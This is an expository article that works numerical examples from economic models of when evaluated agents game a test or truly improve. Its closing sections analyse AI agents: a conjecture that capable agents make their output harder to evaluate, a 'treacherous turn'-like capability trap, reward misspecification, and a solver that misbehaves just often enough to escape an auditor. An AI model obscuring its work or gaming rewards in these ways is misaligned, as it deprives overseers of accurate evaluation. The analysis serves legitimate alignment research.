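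A cheating tool with running costs works similarly. Suppose the tool costs 8 to build and 1 per test to keep up to date, the interest rate is 10% per test, and the student expects conditions to stay the same forever. Building the tool is worthwhile if cheating gains at least 1.8 per test, but once it is built, using it is worthwhile as long as cheating gains at least 1. With a reward of 1 per point, students start cheating at an ability of about 3.8 and stop only if their ability falls below 2.8. When conditions fluctuate, Dixit's result implies a wider gap between these two thresholds. A student without the tool may wait to avoid building one that soon becomes useless, and a student who has it may keep it through a period of low gains to avoid rebuilding it later.

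*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends this kind of analysis to a broad class of random processes. It finds that the range in which behavior persists tends to widen as sunk costs rise, while the effect of greater volatility depends on the process. More persistent shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave. By analogy, cheaters should respond more to a rule change they expect to last than to a temporary crackdown.

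Preventing gaming can thus be easier for an evaluator than ending it. One remedy is to make students repeat the set-up, for example by writing new questions so that the old answer key is useless.

### When improvement lasts too

Knowledge can also outlast the test a student learned it for. Whether repeated testing encourages cheating depends on which investment lasts longer. Suppose four tests cover the same material, each with a pass mark of 10, and the set-up cost is 8. If knowledge lasts, students do all their studying before the first test.

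| What lasts from test to test | Total saving from cheating, before set-up costs | Total set-up cost | Who cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200/(a + 4) | 32 | Ability up to 2.25 |
| The cheating tool | 200/(a + 4) | 8 | Ability up to 21 |
| The tool and the knowledge | 50/(a + 16) | 8 | Nobody |

If the tool lasts but the knowledge doesn't, students can spread the tool's one-off cost over four tests, and many more of them cheat. If the knowledge lasts too, each point of studying counts on all four tests, while the marginal cost of cheating recurs on every test. Cheating then never saves more than about 3, so even a lasting tool isn't worth building.

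Studying has the same advantage in Harris and colleagues' repeated classroom, where a unit of cheating is worth 1.5 times as much as a unit of studying in the current round. If students keep everything they learn, one later round more than makes up the difference. If only a tenth of the effect carries over, making up the difference takes five later rounds, and students start to cheat much earlier in the course.

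Harris and colleagues also replace the fixed budget of effort with costs that rise with the square of each kind of effort. Students then put in some of each kind in every round. In a three-round course with the same rates and full retention, they put 3, 2 and 1 units of effort into studying in successive rounds and 3 units into cheating each time, so cheating's share of their effort rises from 50% to 60% to 75%. In a longer course, studying takes a larger share of effort in the early rounds, but students still cheat in every round.

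The results of Harris and colleagues also apply when the effects of undesirable effort carry over, though in their main example only the effects of studying do. Suppose students retain everything from studying and half the effect of cheating. Studying then needs two later rounds to match cheating. If two-thirds or more of the effect of cheating carries over, studying never matches it with equal weights. Harris and colleagues call it "somewhat unrealistic" for a student to gain knowledge faster by cheating than by studying. But cheating can have lasting effects in more ordinary circumstances, because a reusable answer key can keep raising scores without giving the student any knowledge.

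Lasting improvement can itself require an investment that only some agents find worthwhile. Huang and colleagues find a range of intermediate pass marks in which agents close to the mark improve, those further away game the evaluation, and those furthest away do nothing. The less skilled of those who try are the ones who game, as under the pass mark with F = 8, although here there is no set-up cost. Where improvement is sustainable, agents who improve can settle at the pass mark, while the others eventually fall back to the lowest skill level. A small difference in starting skill can therefore become permanent.

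Gaming may even lead to real improvement later and make further gaming unnecessary, which is the opposite of hysteresis. In Huang and colleagues' model, reaching a higher level also increases an agent's skill, as when a teacher gives more attention to students with good marks. In one simulation with five levels, the agent reaches the top by gaming, then repeatedly drops a level and games its way back. Its skill grows in the meantime, until a single real improvement is enough to keep it at the top and it stops gaming.

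### Incentives on the edge of collapse

Jumps can also occur without a set-up cost if the payoff curves upward at first and levels off later, so that a little effort achieves almost nothing and a moderate amount achieves a lot. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, the chance of promotion follows such an S-shaped curve. Under the paper's main assumptions, a short-sighted agent makes no effort below a certain skill, the most effort just above it, and less the closer its skill is to the target. All of this effort is gaming, because gaming has the lower immediate cost in that model.

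In Bond and Gomes's model, the manager's payoff has the same general shape, convex and then concave. The best contracts are generally so fragile that a small change in the underlying conditions can make the manager's effort collapse.

A simple example shows why an employer might choose such a contract. Let e be the manager's effort as a fraction of full effort. The chance of earning a bonus is 3e² − 2e³, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Effort costs the manager 9e. With a bonus of 8, the manager's best positive effort is 75%, which gives an 84% chance of the bonus. The expected bonus is then 6.75, which equals the cost of the effort, so the manager is indifferent between working this hard and doing nothing. With any smaller bonus, the manager does nothing.

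A larger bonus would get slightly more effort, but the employer would also pay more for the effort it already gets. If full effort is worth between 9 and 27 to the employer, and lower effort proportionally less, the most profitable bonus is exactly 8. That bonus saves money by leaving no margin for a rise in the cost of effort, so if the cost of full effort then goes from 9 to 9.1, effort falls from 75% to zero.

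An evaluator who pays for deterrence can end up in the same position. Suppose a school's ablest student has an ability of 8, grades give a reward of 1 per point, and raising the expected penalty for cheating requires more exam supervisors. The cheapest policy that prevents cheating is a fixed expected penalty just above 8. If that student's ability then rises by 5%, cheating becomes worthwhile, the gaming share goes from zero to 68%, and the score goes from about 8 to 26, with no earlier cheating to warn the school.

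Huang and colleagues use simulations to show how much such a margin can matter when the evaluator has imperfect information. They designed a sequence of pass marks from an estimate of how much skill agents retain, then simulated how the agents would respond. When the estimate was correct, no agents were gaming at the end of the simulation. When it was 10% too high, all of them were, and the evaluator lost 82% of the value of the design. When it was 10% too low, there was no gaming and the evaluator lost only 0.4%.

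## Choosing between cheap gaming and reliable improvement: sharp choices, gradual totals

In most of the examples so far, students have known how many points their studying or cheating would bring. In practice, a copied answer may be wrong, and a week of revision may cover topics that aren't on the test. A student who needs only a few more points can risk a less reliable method than one who needs many. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show how this affects who games the test.

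Their agents can game, improve or do nothing, but can't mix gaming with improvement. Gaming and improvement each have a fixed cost and add a random number of points to the agent's starting score. Improvement costs at least as much as gaming, but it is at least as likely to bring the agent up to the pass mark, whatever the agent's starting score. Economists call this advantage *first-order stochastic dominance*.

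If passing is worth 1 and the agent is d points below the mark, the payoff of each action is

(chance that the action adds at least d points) − (cost of the action).

Doing nothing has a payoff of zero. An agent does nothing if it already passes, or if it is so far below the mark that neither gaming nor improving would have a positive payoff.

Agents just below the mark game. They need so few points that either action is almost certain to be enough, so they have little reason to pay more for the reliable one. Further from the mark, the choice depends on how much more improvement costs. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's Proposition 2 covers cases where the payoffs of the two actions are equal at no more than one distance in the range where gaming might still work and improvement might still fail. It gives three possible patterns:

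| Cost of improvement | Choices, from furthest below the mark to just below it |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing, improve, game |
| Moderate | Nothing, game, improve, game |
| High | Nothing, game |

Moving the pass mark moves the boundaries between these groups, but the pattern depends only on the costs and gains.

### An example with uniform gains

Suppose gaming costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 1 point, while improvement costs C and adds between 0 and 2 points, with every amount in each range equally likely. A student who needs d points, where d is at most 1, has a 1 − d chance of getting them by gaming and a 1 − d/2 chance by improving. Subtracting the costs gives payoffs of 0.9 − d for gaming and 1 − d/2 − C for improvement. The table shows the results when C is 0.3.

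| Points below the mark | Chance of passing by gaming | Chance of passing by improving | Payoff of gaming | Payoff of improving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 0.8 | 0.65 | Game |
| 0.3 | 70% | 85% | 0.6 | 0.55 | Game |
| 0.4 | 60% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.3 | Improve |
| 1.2 | 0% | 40% | −0.1 | 0.1 | Improve |
| 1.5 | 0% | 25% | −0.1 | −0.05 | Nothing |

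Students game the evaluation if they are less than 0.4 below the mark, improve if they are 0.4 to 1.4 below it, and otherwise do nothing. At 0.4, improving gives a chance of passing 20 percentage points higher than gaming does, which exactly offsets its extra cost of 0.2.

As the cost of improvement, C, rises, the group that improves shrinks from both sides. Students game when they are less than 2C − 0.2 below the mark and give up when they are more than 2 − 2C below it. The group that improves is therefore 2.2 − 4C wide, which is 1 when C is 0.3 and only 0.2 when C is 0.5. It vanishes at C = 0.55. Above that cost, everyone less than 0.9 below the mark games, and nobody improves.

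Students who can barely reach the mark may also choose gaming, as in the pattern for moderate costs. Suppose gaming now adds 0 to 2 points and improvement adds 1 to 2, at the same costs of 0.1 and 0.3. Students less than 0.4 below the mark game, those 0.4 to 1.6 below it improve, and those 1.6 to 1.8 below it game. At 1.7 below, improving gives a 30% chance of passing, which is worth only its cost of 0.3. Gaming gives a 15% chance, which is worth more than its cost of 0.1.

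### Why the effect of ability isn't monotone

Suppose ability means a higher starting score. In the first example, students with the lowest ability do nothing, those with more ability improve, those with still more game the evaluation, and those with the most do nothing because their scores are already high enough. Gaming is most attractive to students whose starting scores fall just short, which Alhanouti and Naghizadeh compare with reports of cheating by students with high grades.

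In Huang and colleagues' model, the agents close to the mark can be the ones who improve, because skill lasts from one test to the next. Here there is only one test, and improvement takes the same effort whether the student needs one point or a tenth of a point.

The result also depends on what ability changes. If ability lowers the cost of improvement but doesn't change the starting score, a student half a point below the mark games while C is above 0.35 and improves once it falls below that. Rising ability then moves the student from gaming to improvement.

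The evaluator can also change a student's choice by moving the mark. If the mark is 1, a student with a score of 0.7 is 0.3 below it and games. If the evaluator raises the mark to 1.2, the same student is 0.5 below it and improves, but a student with a score of 1.1, who used to pass without doing anything, now games. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find conditions under which a firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher mark than one that doesn't. Unqualified applicants then game less, and if improvement takes little effort, they improve more. Qualified applicants game more, but the firm wants to accept them anyway. If most applicants are unqualified and some of the conditions fail, the firm may raise the mark so far that fewer unqualified applicants find improvement worthwhile.

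Alhanouti and Naghizadeh test these results in simulations based on American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Gaming, such as paying to be listed on someone else's credit account, costs 0.2 and adds between 0.07 and 0.45 to the score. For unqualified applicants, improvement costs 0.3 and adds between 0.45 and 0.85. With these numbers, unqualified applicants game if they are less than about 0.11 below the mark and improve if they are between about 0.11 and 0.7 below it.

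These gains look far too large. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh start from reports that gaming adds 7 to 45 points and improvement adds 45 to 85, and they appear to treat 100 points as the full range. But they use FICO scores, which run from 300 to 850, so 45 points is about 8% of the range, not 45%. With realistic gains, both groups would be much narrower, and most applicants well below the mark would do nothing.

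### How individual jumps add up to a smooth total

Every student in the first example switches abruptly from improving to gaming at 0.4 below the mark. A whole class may still appear to change gradually, because the students don't all reach that point at the same time. Suppose the starting scores are spread evenly over a range of 1 point, and the average rises from one year to the next.

| Class average | Do nothing (too far below) | Improve | Game | Already pass | Gaming share of the points gained |
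|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 below the mark | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 below | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 below | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.25 below | 0% | 35% | 40% | 25% | 36% |
| At the mark | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 above | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The last column accounts for improvement adding 1 point on average and gaming only 0.5. This gaming share rises smoothly to 100%, even though no student does both. As the class average rises from 0.5 below the mark to the mark itself, the gaming share goes from 25% to 67%. The proportion of students who game stays at 40%, but fewer students improve. A teacher could therefore conclude that nothing had changed or that the problem was getting worse, depending on whether they tracked only the number of students who game or the gaming share.

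The same thing happens with the sharp switch from linear costs, which comes at an ability of 4 in the running example. If we replace the 4 in the cost of cheating, 4/a², with a number that varies between students, each student's crossing point a* equals that number. The gaming share of a large group of students of ability a, all seeking the same number of points, is then the fraction of them who have passed their own crossing point:

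average gaming share at ability a = the fraction of students with a* below a.

If crossing points are spread evenly between 2 and 6, the average share rises in a straight line from zero at an ability of 2 to 100% at an ability of 6. If they all lie between 3.9 and 4.1, the group switches almost as abruptly as one student would. Smoothing therefore requires a wide spread of crossing points, and having many students isn't enough.

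Differences between tasks have the same effect on a single student. Cheating may be easy on take-home essays and hard in a supervised exam, so each task has its own crossing point. As the student's ability rises, they switch from studying to cheating on one task after another, and the share of tasks they cheat on rises gradually. But if 30% of the tasks use the same automatic grader with the same flaw, the student may start cheating on all of them at once, and the share then jumps by 30 percentage points.

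Even detailed data on averages may not show whether individuals switch or mix. With marginal costs that rise in proportion to the amount (k = 2), a student of ability a in the running example has a gaming share of a/(a + 4). A group of students who each switch abruptly has exactly the same average gaming share if, for every a, a fraction a/(a + 4) of them have crossing points below a. At an ability of 4, half the points come from cheating whether every student gets half their points that way or half the students only cheat and the rest only study.

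### When costs differ from person to person

*Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) analyzes a population where people differ in cost instead of starting score. Each person can comply with a standard, cheat or abstain. Complying costs a person c, and cheating costs κc, where the fraction κ (kappa) is the same for everyone. The evaluator rewards people based on a noisy signal. Let S1, Sχ and S0 be the chances of a reward for someone who complies, cheats or abstains, and let r be the size of the reward.

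Complying instead of cheating raises the expected reward by r(S1 − Sχ) and costs an extra (1 − κ)c. Cheating instead of abstaining raises it by r(Sχ − S0) and costs κc. When cheating occurs at all, people therefore

- comply if c is at most r(S1 − Sχ)/(1 − κ),
- cheat if c is above that but below r(Sχ − S0)/κ, and
- abstain if c is higher still.

If needing less effort is a sign of high ability, the ablest people comply, the middle group cheats and the least able abstain. Cheating takes the same fraction of the effort of complying, whatever a person's ability. But it saves an able person very little effort, while the lost chance of a reward is the same for everyone. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, by contrast, the people closest to success cheat, because the two methods are almost equally likely to work for them and the difference in effort stays the same.

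In one of Penn and Patty's examples, r is 3 and κ is 0.4, and costs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People with negative costs would comply without a reward. Signals also have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for people who abstain, 1.75 for those who cheat and 2 for those who comply. The most accurate single cutoff is 1.11. With that cutoff, everyone with a cost below about 0.37 complies and almost everyone else cheats, so 65% comply and 35% cheat.

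Each person switches sharply between cheating and real improvement, but the totals change smoothly. If the evaluator keeps the cutoff at 1.11 and makes cheating harder by raising κ from 0.4 to 0.6, cheating falls from 35% to 29%. It falls to 12% when κ is 0.8 and disappears when κ reaches about 0.89.

Penn and Patty also find that cheating falls from 35% to 21% if the evaluator rejects only people whose signals are between −0.04 and 1.28, and rewards those with lower or higher signals. Some people abstain instead of cheating because they might be rewarded for a low signal. The share of correct decisions rises from 61% to 62%, though the evaluator must reward some people it has good reason to think didn't comply.

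#### When people don't know their own scores

Being just below the pass mark can tempt a student to game an exam only if they know how their score compares with the mark. In the model from *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), people know whether they are qualified and how qualified and unqualified people tend to score, but not what their own score will be. Unqualified people choose between working to become qualified and imitating someone who already is, for example by hiring an impostor to take the exam. Qualified people do neither, because neither would improve their prospects.

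An impostor earns the same kind of score as a qualified student, but the evaluator catches and rejects some impostors. Successful improvement makes a person qualified, while failed improvement leaves them unqualified but raises their likely score a little. Undetected gaming therefore has a better result than failed improvement. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, improvement always makes the person qualified, though their score may still be too low to pass.

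The costs of improving and gaming vary randomly between people, so the fraction of unqualified people who game changes continuously with the pass mark. Xie and colleagues prove that the shape of this relationship depends on the sum of the probability that improvement succeeds and the probability that the evaluator catches gaming. If the sum is at least 1, gaming becomes steadily more common as the pass mark rises. If it is less than 1, gaming becomes more common up to some mark and less common after that.

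For example, suppose scores average 2 for qualified people and 1 for those who try to improve and fail, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Improvement succeeds half the time. Acceptance is worth 1, and the cost of gaming minus the cost of improvement varies between people with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Pass mark | Share who game if the evaluator catches 20% | Share who game if the evaluator catches 60% |
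|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 51% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 76% | 10% |
| 3 | 64% | 39% |
| 4 | 52% | 49% |

When the pass mark is low, most people who try to improve will pass even if they don't become qualified, so they have little reason to game the test and risk getting caught. When the mark is very high, almost nobody passes by gaming or by improving, so people choose whichever takes less effort. At marks in between, gaming helps people more than an honest attempt that fails half the time, if detection is weak.

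Raising the mark from 0 to 2 thus encourages gaming in both columns. In the uniform example, a higher mark could instead lead a student to switch from gaming to improving, because the student knew the distance to the mark and needed a more reliable method once that distance grew. In Xie and colleagues' model, a higher mark mainly hurts people whose attempts to improve have failed.

### Noisy choices

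The abrupt switches so far also depend on agents always choosing the better option, even if it is better by a tiny amount. Economists often assume instead that people make mistakes, and make them more often when the options are close. In the standard version, called *logit choice*, an agent games with probability

1/(1 + e^(−D/λ)),

where D is the payoff of gaming minus the payoff of improvement, and λ (lambda) is the amount of noise. An agent for whom the two are equally good games half the time. As λ approaches zero, the agent almost always picks the better option, and the sharp switch returns.

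In the running example, earning 10 points costs 10/a by studying and 40/a² by cheating, so D is 10/a − 40/a². The table shows how often a student cheats when they must choose one method for the whole test.

| Ability | D | No noise | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | −1.11 | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | Either | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 100% | 83% | 60% |
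| 8 | 0.625 | 100% | 92% | 65% |
| 16 | 0.47 | 100% | 87% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.096 | 100% | 59% | 52% |

Noise turns the jump in cheating at an ability of 4 into a gradual rise and makes cheating less common again at high ability. At an ability of 100, cheating takes only 4% as much effort as studying, but studying takes just 0.1 units of effort. The difference is so small that the student chooses almost at random.

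This reversal depends on the assumption that the noise stays the same size as costs fall. If students instead misjudge each cost by a percentage, the relevant difference is between the logarithms of the costs, and the chance of cheating becomes

1/(1 + (q/p)^(1/λ)).

In the running example, q/p is 4/a, so with λ = 1 the student cheats with probability a/(a + 4), which keeps rising with ability. This is also the gaming share of a student with curvature k = 2. In general, a noise level of λ gives the same curve as a curvature of 1 + λ.

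With logit noise of a fixed size, a longer test makes the switch sharper. Requiring 100 points instead of 10 makes D ten times as large, so students make fewer mistakes. With rising marginal costs that start above zero, however, a longer test made the shift more gradual.

Repeating the same task is a more direct way to tell the explanations apart. A student who mixes will get part of the score by cheating on every attempt. A student who switches abruptly, but at different abilities for different tasks, will make the same choice each time. A student with noisy choices will sometimes cheat and sometimes study, even though neither the task nor the student has changed.

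### Why higher stakes reveal who is good at gaming

Scores can become less useful when agents differ in how well they game, even if everyone's behavior changes smoothly. Frankel and Kartik show this using the two traits described earlier, an agent's natural action and its gaming ability.

In the simplest version, an agent with natural action η (eta) and gaming ability γ (gamma) can raise its score by g points at a cost of g²/(2mγ), where m describes how easy the score is to manipulate. The evaluator gives a reward of w for each point. The agent games until the next point would cost w, which gives g = wmγ. Writing s for wm, the strength of the incentive to game, we get

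score = η + sγ.

Raising the stakes, s, multiplies the effect of gaming ability but doesn't change the effect of the natural action. Suppose Ann has a natural score of 60 and a gaming ability of 5, and Ben has a natural score of 50 and a gaming ability of 20. Ann leads by 60 to 50 when s is 0, but Ben leads by 70 to 65 when s is 1. Both students game steadily more as s rises, but a college with one place to offer switches abruptly from Ann to Ben when s passes 2/3.

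Across a population, we can measure how informative the score is by the share of variation in natural actions that it explains. In the table, both traits are assumed to have the same standard deviation.

| Strength of incentive, s | Traits uncorrelated | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 57% | 0% |
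| 4 | 6% | 43% | 8% |

If the traits are uncorrelated, the rest of the variation in scores comes from gaming ability, so at s = 2 the score mostly measures how well people game. A positive correlation makes this less harmful, because people who are good at gaming also tend to have high natural scores. A negative correlation, which might occur among online sellers who buy fake reviews, can make the score useless, as it does here at s = 2. Frankel and Kartik show that with stronger incentives, a higher score indicates lower quality, which is why the last column rises again to 8%.

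An evaluator who knows this should rely less on the score. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, the evaluator wants each agent's reward to match its natural action as closely as possible. The traits are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1, and m is also 1. If nobody gamed, the best weight on the score would be 1. Once agents respond to that weight, the average squared error is 1 even if the evaluator corrects for the average amount of gaming, the same error as if the evaluator ignored the score.

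An evaluator who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data can settle at about 0.68, where the error is 0.32. The best weight is lower, at about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below the settling weight when the settling weight is positive. Lowering the weight slightly from there barely worsens how the evaluator uses the data, and it reduces gaming, which makes the data noticeably better. But the evaluator has to commit to the lower weight. Once agents respond to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits the data would be 0.74, and raising it to that level would bring the gaming back.

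All of this assumes that the evaluator cares only about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik point out that the conclusion can reverse if the evaluator also values gaming ability. For example, a student who prepares well for an entrance exam may use the same skill to prepare for exams at college.

Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, compared similar Brazilian students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for the country's top universities. Higher stakes widened the score gap between richer and poorer students, as one would expect if richer students prepared more for the test. But higher stakes also made the scores better predictors of how students did in college. So a college that wants to predict its students' results might do better with the high-stakes scores, even though they favor applicants who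 can afford to prepare.

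## A proposed capability threshold for AI agents, and whether the argument holds

The agents discussed so far take the evaluation as given and look for the best response to it. Wang and Huang conjecture that a capable enough AI agent will also spend effort making its work harder to evaluate. If they are right, a new kind of gaming begins at some level of capability.

### Too little effort on what nobody measures

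In Wang and Huang's model, the agent's work has N qualities, such as the accuracy and clarity of a report, and the evaluator measures only K of them. The agent's capability is its budget of effort, B, which it divides among the qualities. Effort e_i on quality i produces an amount g_i(e_i), and each further unit of effort adds less. The principal, meaning the person or company the agent works for, gives quality i a weight of w_i. The agent behaves as if it gave quality i a weight of

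- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluator measures it, and
- (1 − λ)w_i if not.

Here r_i, which is always positive, is the reward the evaluator attaches to the quality. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the principal's real objective. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

According to the paper's Proposition 1, the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities, so the principal gets less than the same budget could have produced. The argument uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each quality to the principal's, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. At the agent's best choice, the last unit of effort is worth the same to it on every quality. If the agent put more effort into an unmeasured quality than the principal would want,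 it would also have to put more than the principal would want into every other quality, because their ratios are at least as high. The total would then exceed the budget.

For example, suppose three qualities are equally important, each with w = 1, and effort e on any one of them produces √e. The evaluator measures the first two with r = 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1, 1 and 0.5. With 9 units of effort, it puts in 4, 4 and 1, which produces 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An even split of 3 each would produce about 5.2.

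The proposition needs one exception when the first unit of effort on a quality has only a limited return. If the quality matters so little that even the principal would put no effort into it at the current budget, the agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

Wang and Huang call the ratio of the two weights the *distortion index*. Developers can often calculate it before releasing a model, because they can inspect the reward model, the part of the training system that scores answers. If the reward model overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy, the index predicts sycophancy. The index is useful for ranking qualities, but Wang and Huang also claim that the agent overinvests in a measured quality only if its index is above 1, and the example contradicts this. Both measured qualities have an index of exactly 1, yet each gets 4 units of effort instead of 3, because the agent has to put the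 effort it withholds from the third quality into the other two.

### What a larger budget does on its own

If the weights stay fixed, a larger budget B doesn't make this agent neglect the third quality more. When all qualities have the same power-law returns, the share of effort each one gets doesn't depend on B. With returns of ln(1 + e), as in the earlier example, the shares become more even as B grows.

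In this model, a larger budget never lowers the effort on any quality, so the principal always gains from a more capable agent. Wang and Huang's warning about rising capability therefore holds only if something changes the weights.

Other models predict harm from stronger optimization even when the evaluation stays the same. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers want the highest sum of the four scores, but limits on users' attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at 100 or below. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers tell it to maximize only the first two. The total can rise at first, reaching 20 if the system moves to 5 on each. But if no score can go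 below zero, the system ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system converges, it drives everything left out of its objective to the lowest possible level. They give conditions under which the human ends up arbitrarily badly off if that level is low enough. Unlike the agent in Wang and Huang's model, which can only add to qualities that start at zero, this system can take away things people already have, and it gives no weight to what the designers left out.

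Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also keep the evaluation fixed in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They prove that even a very imperfect reward can improve on a baseline if the agent optimizes it weakly enough. Under further assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

A simplified version shows how the outcome can get better and then worse without any jump in behavior. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 policies:

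- 899 are useless, with a measured reward of 0 and a true value of 0.
- 100 are helpful, with a measured reward of 1 and a true value of 0.1.
- One is harmful, with a measured reward of 2 and a true value of −1.

With no optimization, the agent picks a policy at random. Optimization pressure t multiplies the odds of each policy by e^(t × its measured reward). The average true value rises from 0.009 at t = 0 to 0.017 at t = 1, then falls to −0.06 at t = 3 and −0.54 at t = 5. Meanwhile, the chance that the agent picks the harmful policy rises smoothly from 0.1% to 58%. So if outcomes start to get worse as capability increases, the agent hasn't necessarily begun to do something new.

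### The two conjectures

Wang and Huang distinguish two regimes. In the *Goodhart regime*, the agent shifts effort toward what the evaluator measures but does not interfere with the evaluation. In the *Campbell regime*, it also spends effort m on reducing the number of qualities the evaluator can effectively judge. It does this through its output, for instance by writing code that is hard to follow, rather than by tampering with the evaluator's software.

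Conjecture 1 is that there is a critical capability B* below which m is zero and above which m is positive. At B*, the marginal benefit of degrading the evaluation equals the marginal benefit of the work the agent could have done with that effort.

Conjecture 2 is that if the change is sharp enough, the principal may be worse off with an agent somewhat above B* than with one just below it. Wang and Huang call this range a "capability trap". They relate it to Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while weak and defects once strong. In their version, the agent's budget changes but its objective does not.

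They offer a partial argument for B*. An agent with a tiny budget gains a lot from each unit of productive work, so it has none to spare for degrading the evaluation. As the budget grows, productive work has diminishing returns, while the benefit of degrading the evaluation grows with B^β "through the increased gaming payoff". The two returns must therefore be equal at some budget.

Wang and Huang openly call these conjectures. They haven't shown in general that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation keeps rising with capability, and they say a full proof depends on the exact form of the functions. A more basic problem is that they never define β or the gaming payoff, and their objective doesn't contain such a payoff.

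### Why the agent would want to be evaluated

In that objective, measuring quality i only adds to the agent's weight on it, by λr_i. If the evaluator stops measuring that quality, the agent loses λr_i·g_i(e_i) and gains nothing, however it divides its effort. This includes the best division. Degrading the evaluation also uses effort, so the agent chooses m = 0 at every budget, and B* doesn't exist.

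In the example with a budget of 9, the agent's payoff is 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. If it could make the evaluator lose track of the second quality without using any of its budget, its best payoff would fall to 3.7.

The principal might not mind. If the evaluator stopped tracking all three qualities, the agent's weights would be 0.5 each, in the same proportion as the principal's, and the agent would split its effort evenly. The principal would get 5.2 instead of 5, because in this model an agent with no reward to pursue still has the principal's objective.

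The same feature is a problem for Wang and Huang's Proposition 2, their result that evaluation falls behind as an agent gets more tools. Citing Proposition 1, they conclude that the distortion then keeps growing. But Proposition 1 only compares the agent with the ideal and doesn't show that less measurement means more distortion. With many qualities and the weights used here, the principal's loss peaks at about 6% when the evaluator measures a third of the qualities. As the measured share falls from a third to zero, the loss also falls to zero.

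### How to repair the argument

One repair is to assume that the evaluator gives a fixed total reward. A reviewer who can't tell whether a program is secure may still give it an overall grade based on what they can judge. In the example, suppose the agent can obscure the second quality with 1 unit of effort. If it does, reward moves from that quality to the first, and the agent's weights go from 1, 1 and 0.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent can then earn more by concentrating on one quality.

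| Budget | Agent's payoff without obscuring | Agent's payoff with obscuring | Agent's choice | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.87 | Doesn't obscure | 3.33 |
| 5.5 | 3.52 | 3.52 | Either | 3.91 or 3.20 |
| 7 | 3.97 | 4.06 | Obscures | 3.69 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 4.69 | Obscures | 4.26 |
| 16 | 6.00 | 6.42 | Obscures | 5.84 |

Both conjectures now hold. At the threshold, a budget of 5.5, the principal's value falls by 18%, and it doesn't return to its previous level until the agent's budget reaches about 7.7. Proposition 2's conclusion also holds again. If the evaluator measures only one of 97 equally important qualities and puts all the reward on it, the principal gets 20% of what the same effort could have produced.

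However, finding this threshold requires comparing total payoffs, as with a set-up cost, because the marginal condition in Conjecture 1 doesn't locate it. Suppose the agent can obscure the second quality partially, at a proportional cost. Obscuring it slightly moves a little reward between two equally rewarded qualities, which gains the agent almost nothing at any budget. The agent benefits only from obscuring a lot, so it still jumps from no obscuring to full obscuring at a budget of 5.5.

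#### Something to hide

Another repair is to add penalties to the evaluation's rewards. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that punishing an offense discourages people from committing it but gives those who still do more reason to cover it up. Punishing the cover-up has the same drawback, since it gives people more reason to conceal that too. Sanchirico therefore favors investigations and procedures that make evidence harder to conceal, for example by exploiting how hard it is for a group to keep its story straight. If an evaluator deducted points for security flaws, r_i would be negative for flaws, and an agent whose code had them would gain from making them hard to find.

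Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, write the missing payoff into their model explicitly. One AI model, the solver, answers questions and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the answers. The solver gets an extra payoff Ω from misbehaving, such as giving a persuasive but wrong answer. It prefers to behave if

(chance of an audit) × (reward for passing − reward for getting caught) > Ω.

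The auditor earns a reward for catching misbehavior, but each audit uses resources, so the auditor won't keep checking a solver that always behaves. In equilibrium, the solver misbehaves just often enough to make auditing barely worthwhile.

Suppose getting caught lowers the solver's payoff by 2 relative to passing. The auditor gains 1 from each catch and loses 0.1 on each audit, with no extra penalty for a false alarm. The solver then misbehaves 10% of the time. If greater capability raises Ω from 0.5 to 1.5, the chance of an audit rises from 25% to 75%, but the rate of misbehavior doesn't change. Once Ω passes 2, even certain detection doesn't deter the solver, and it always misbehaves.

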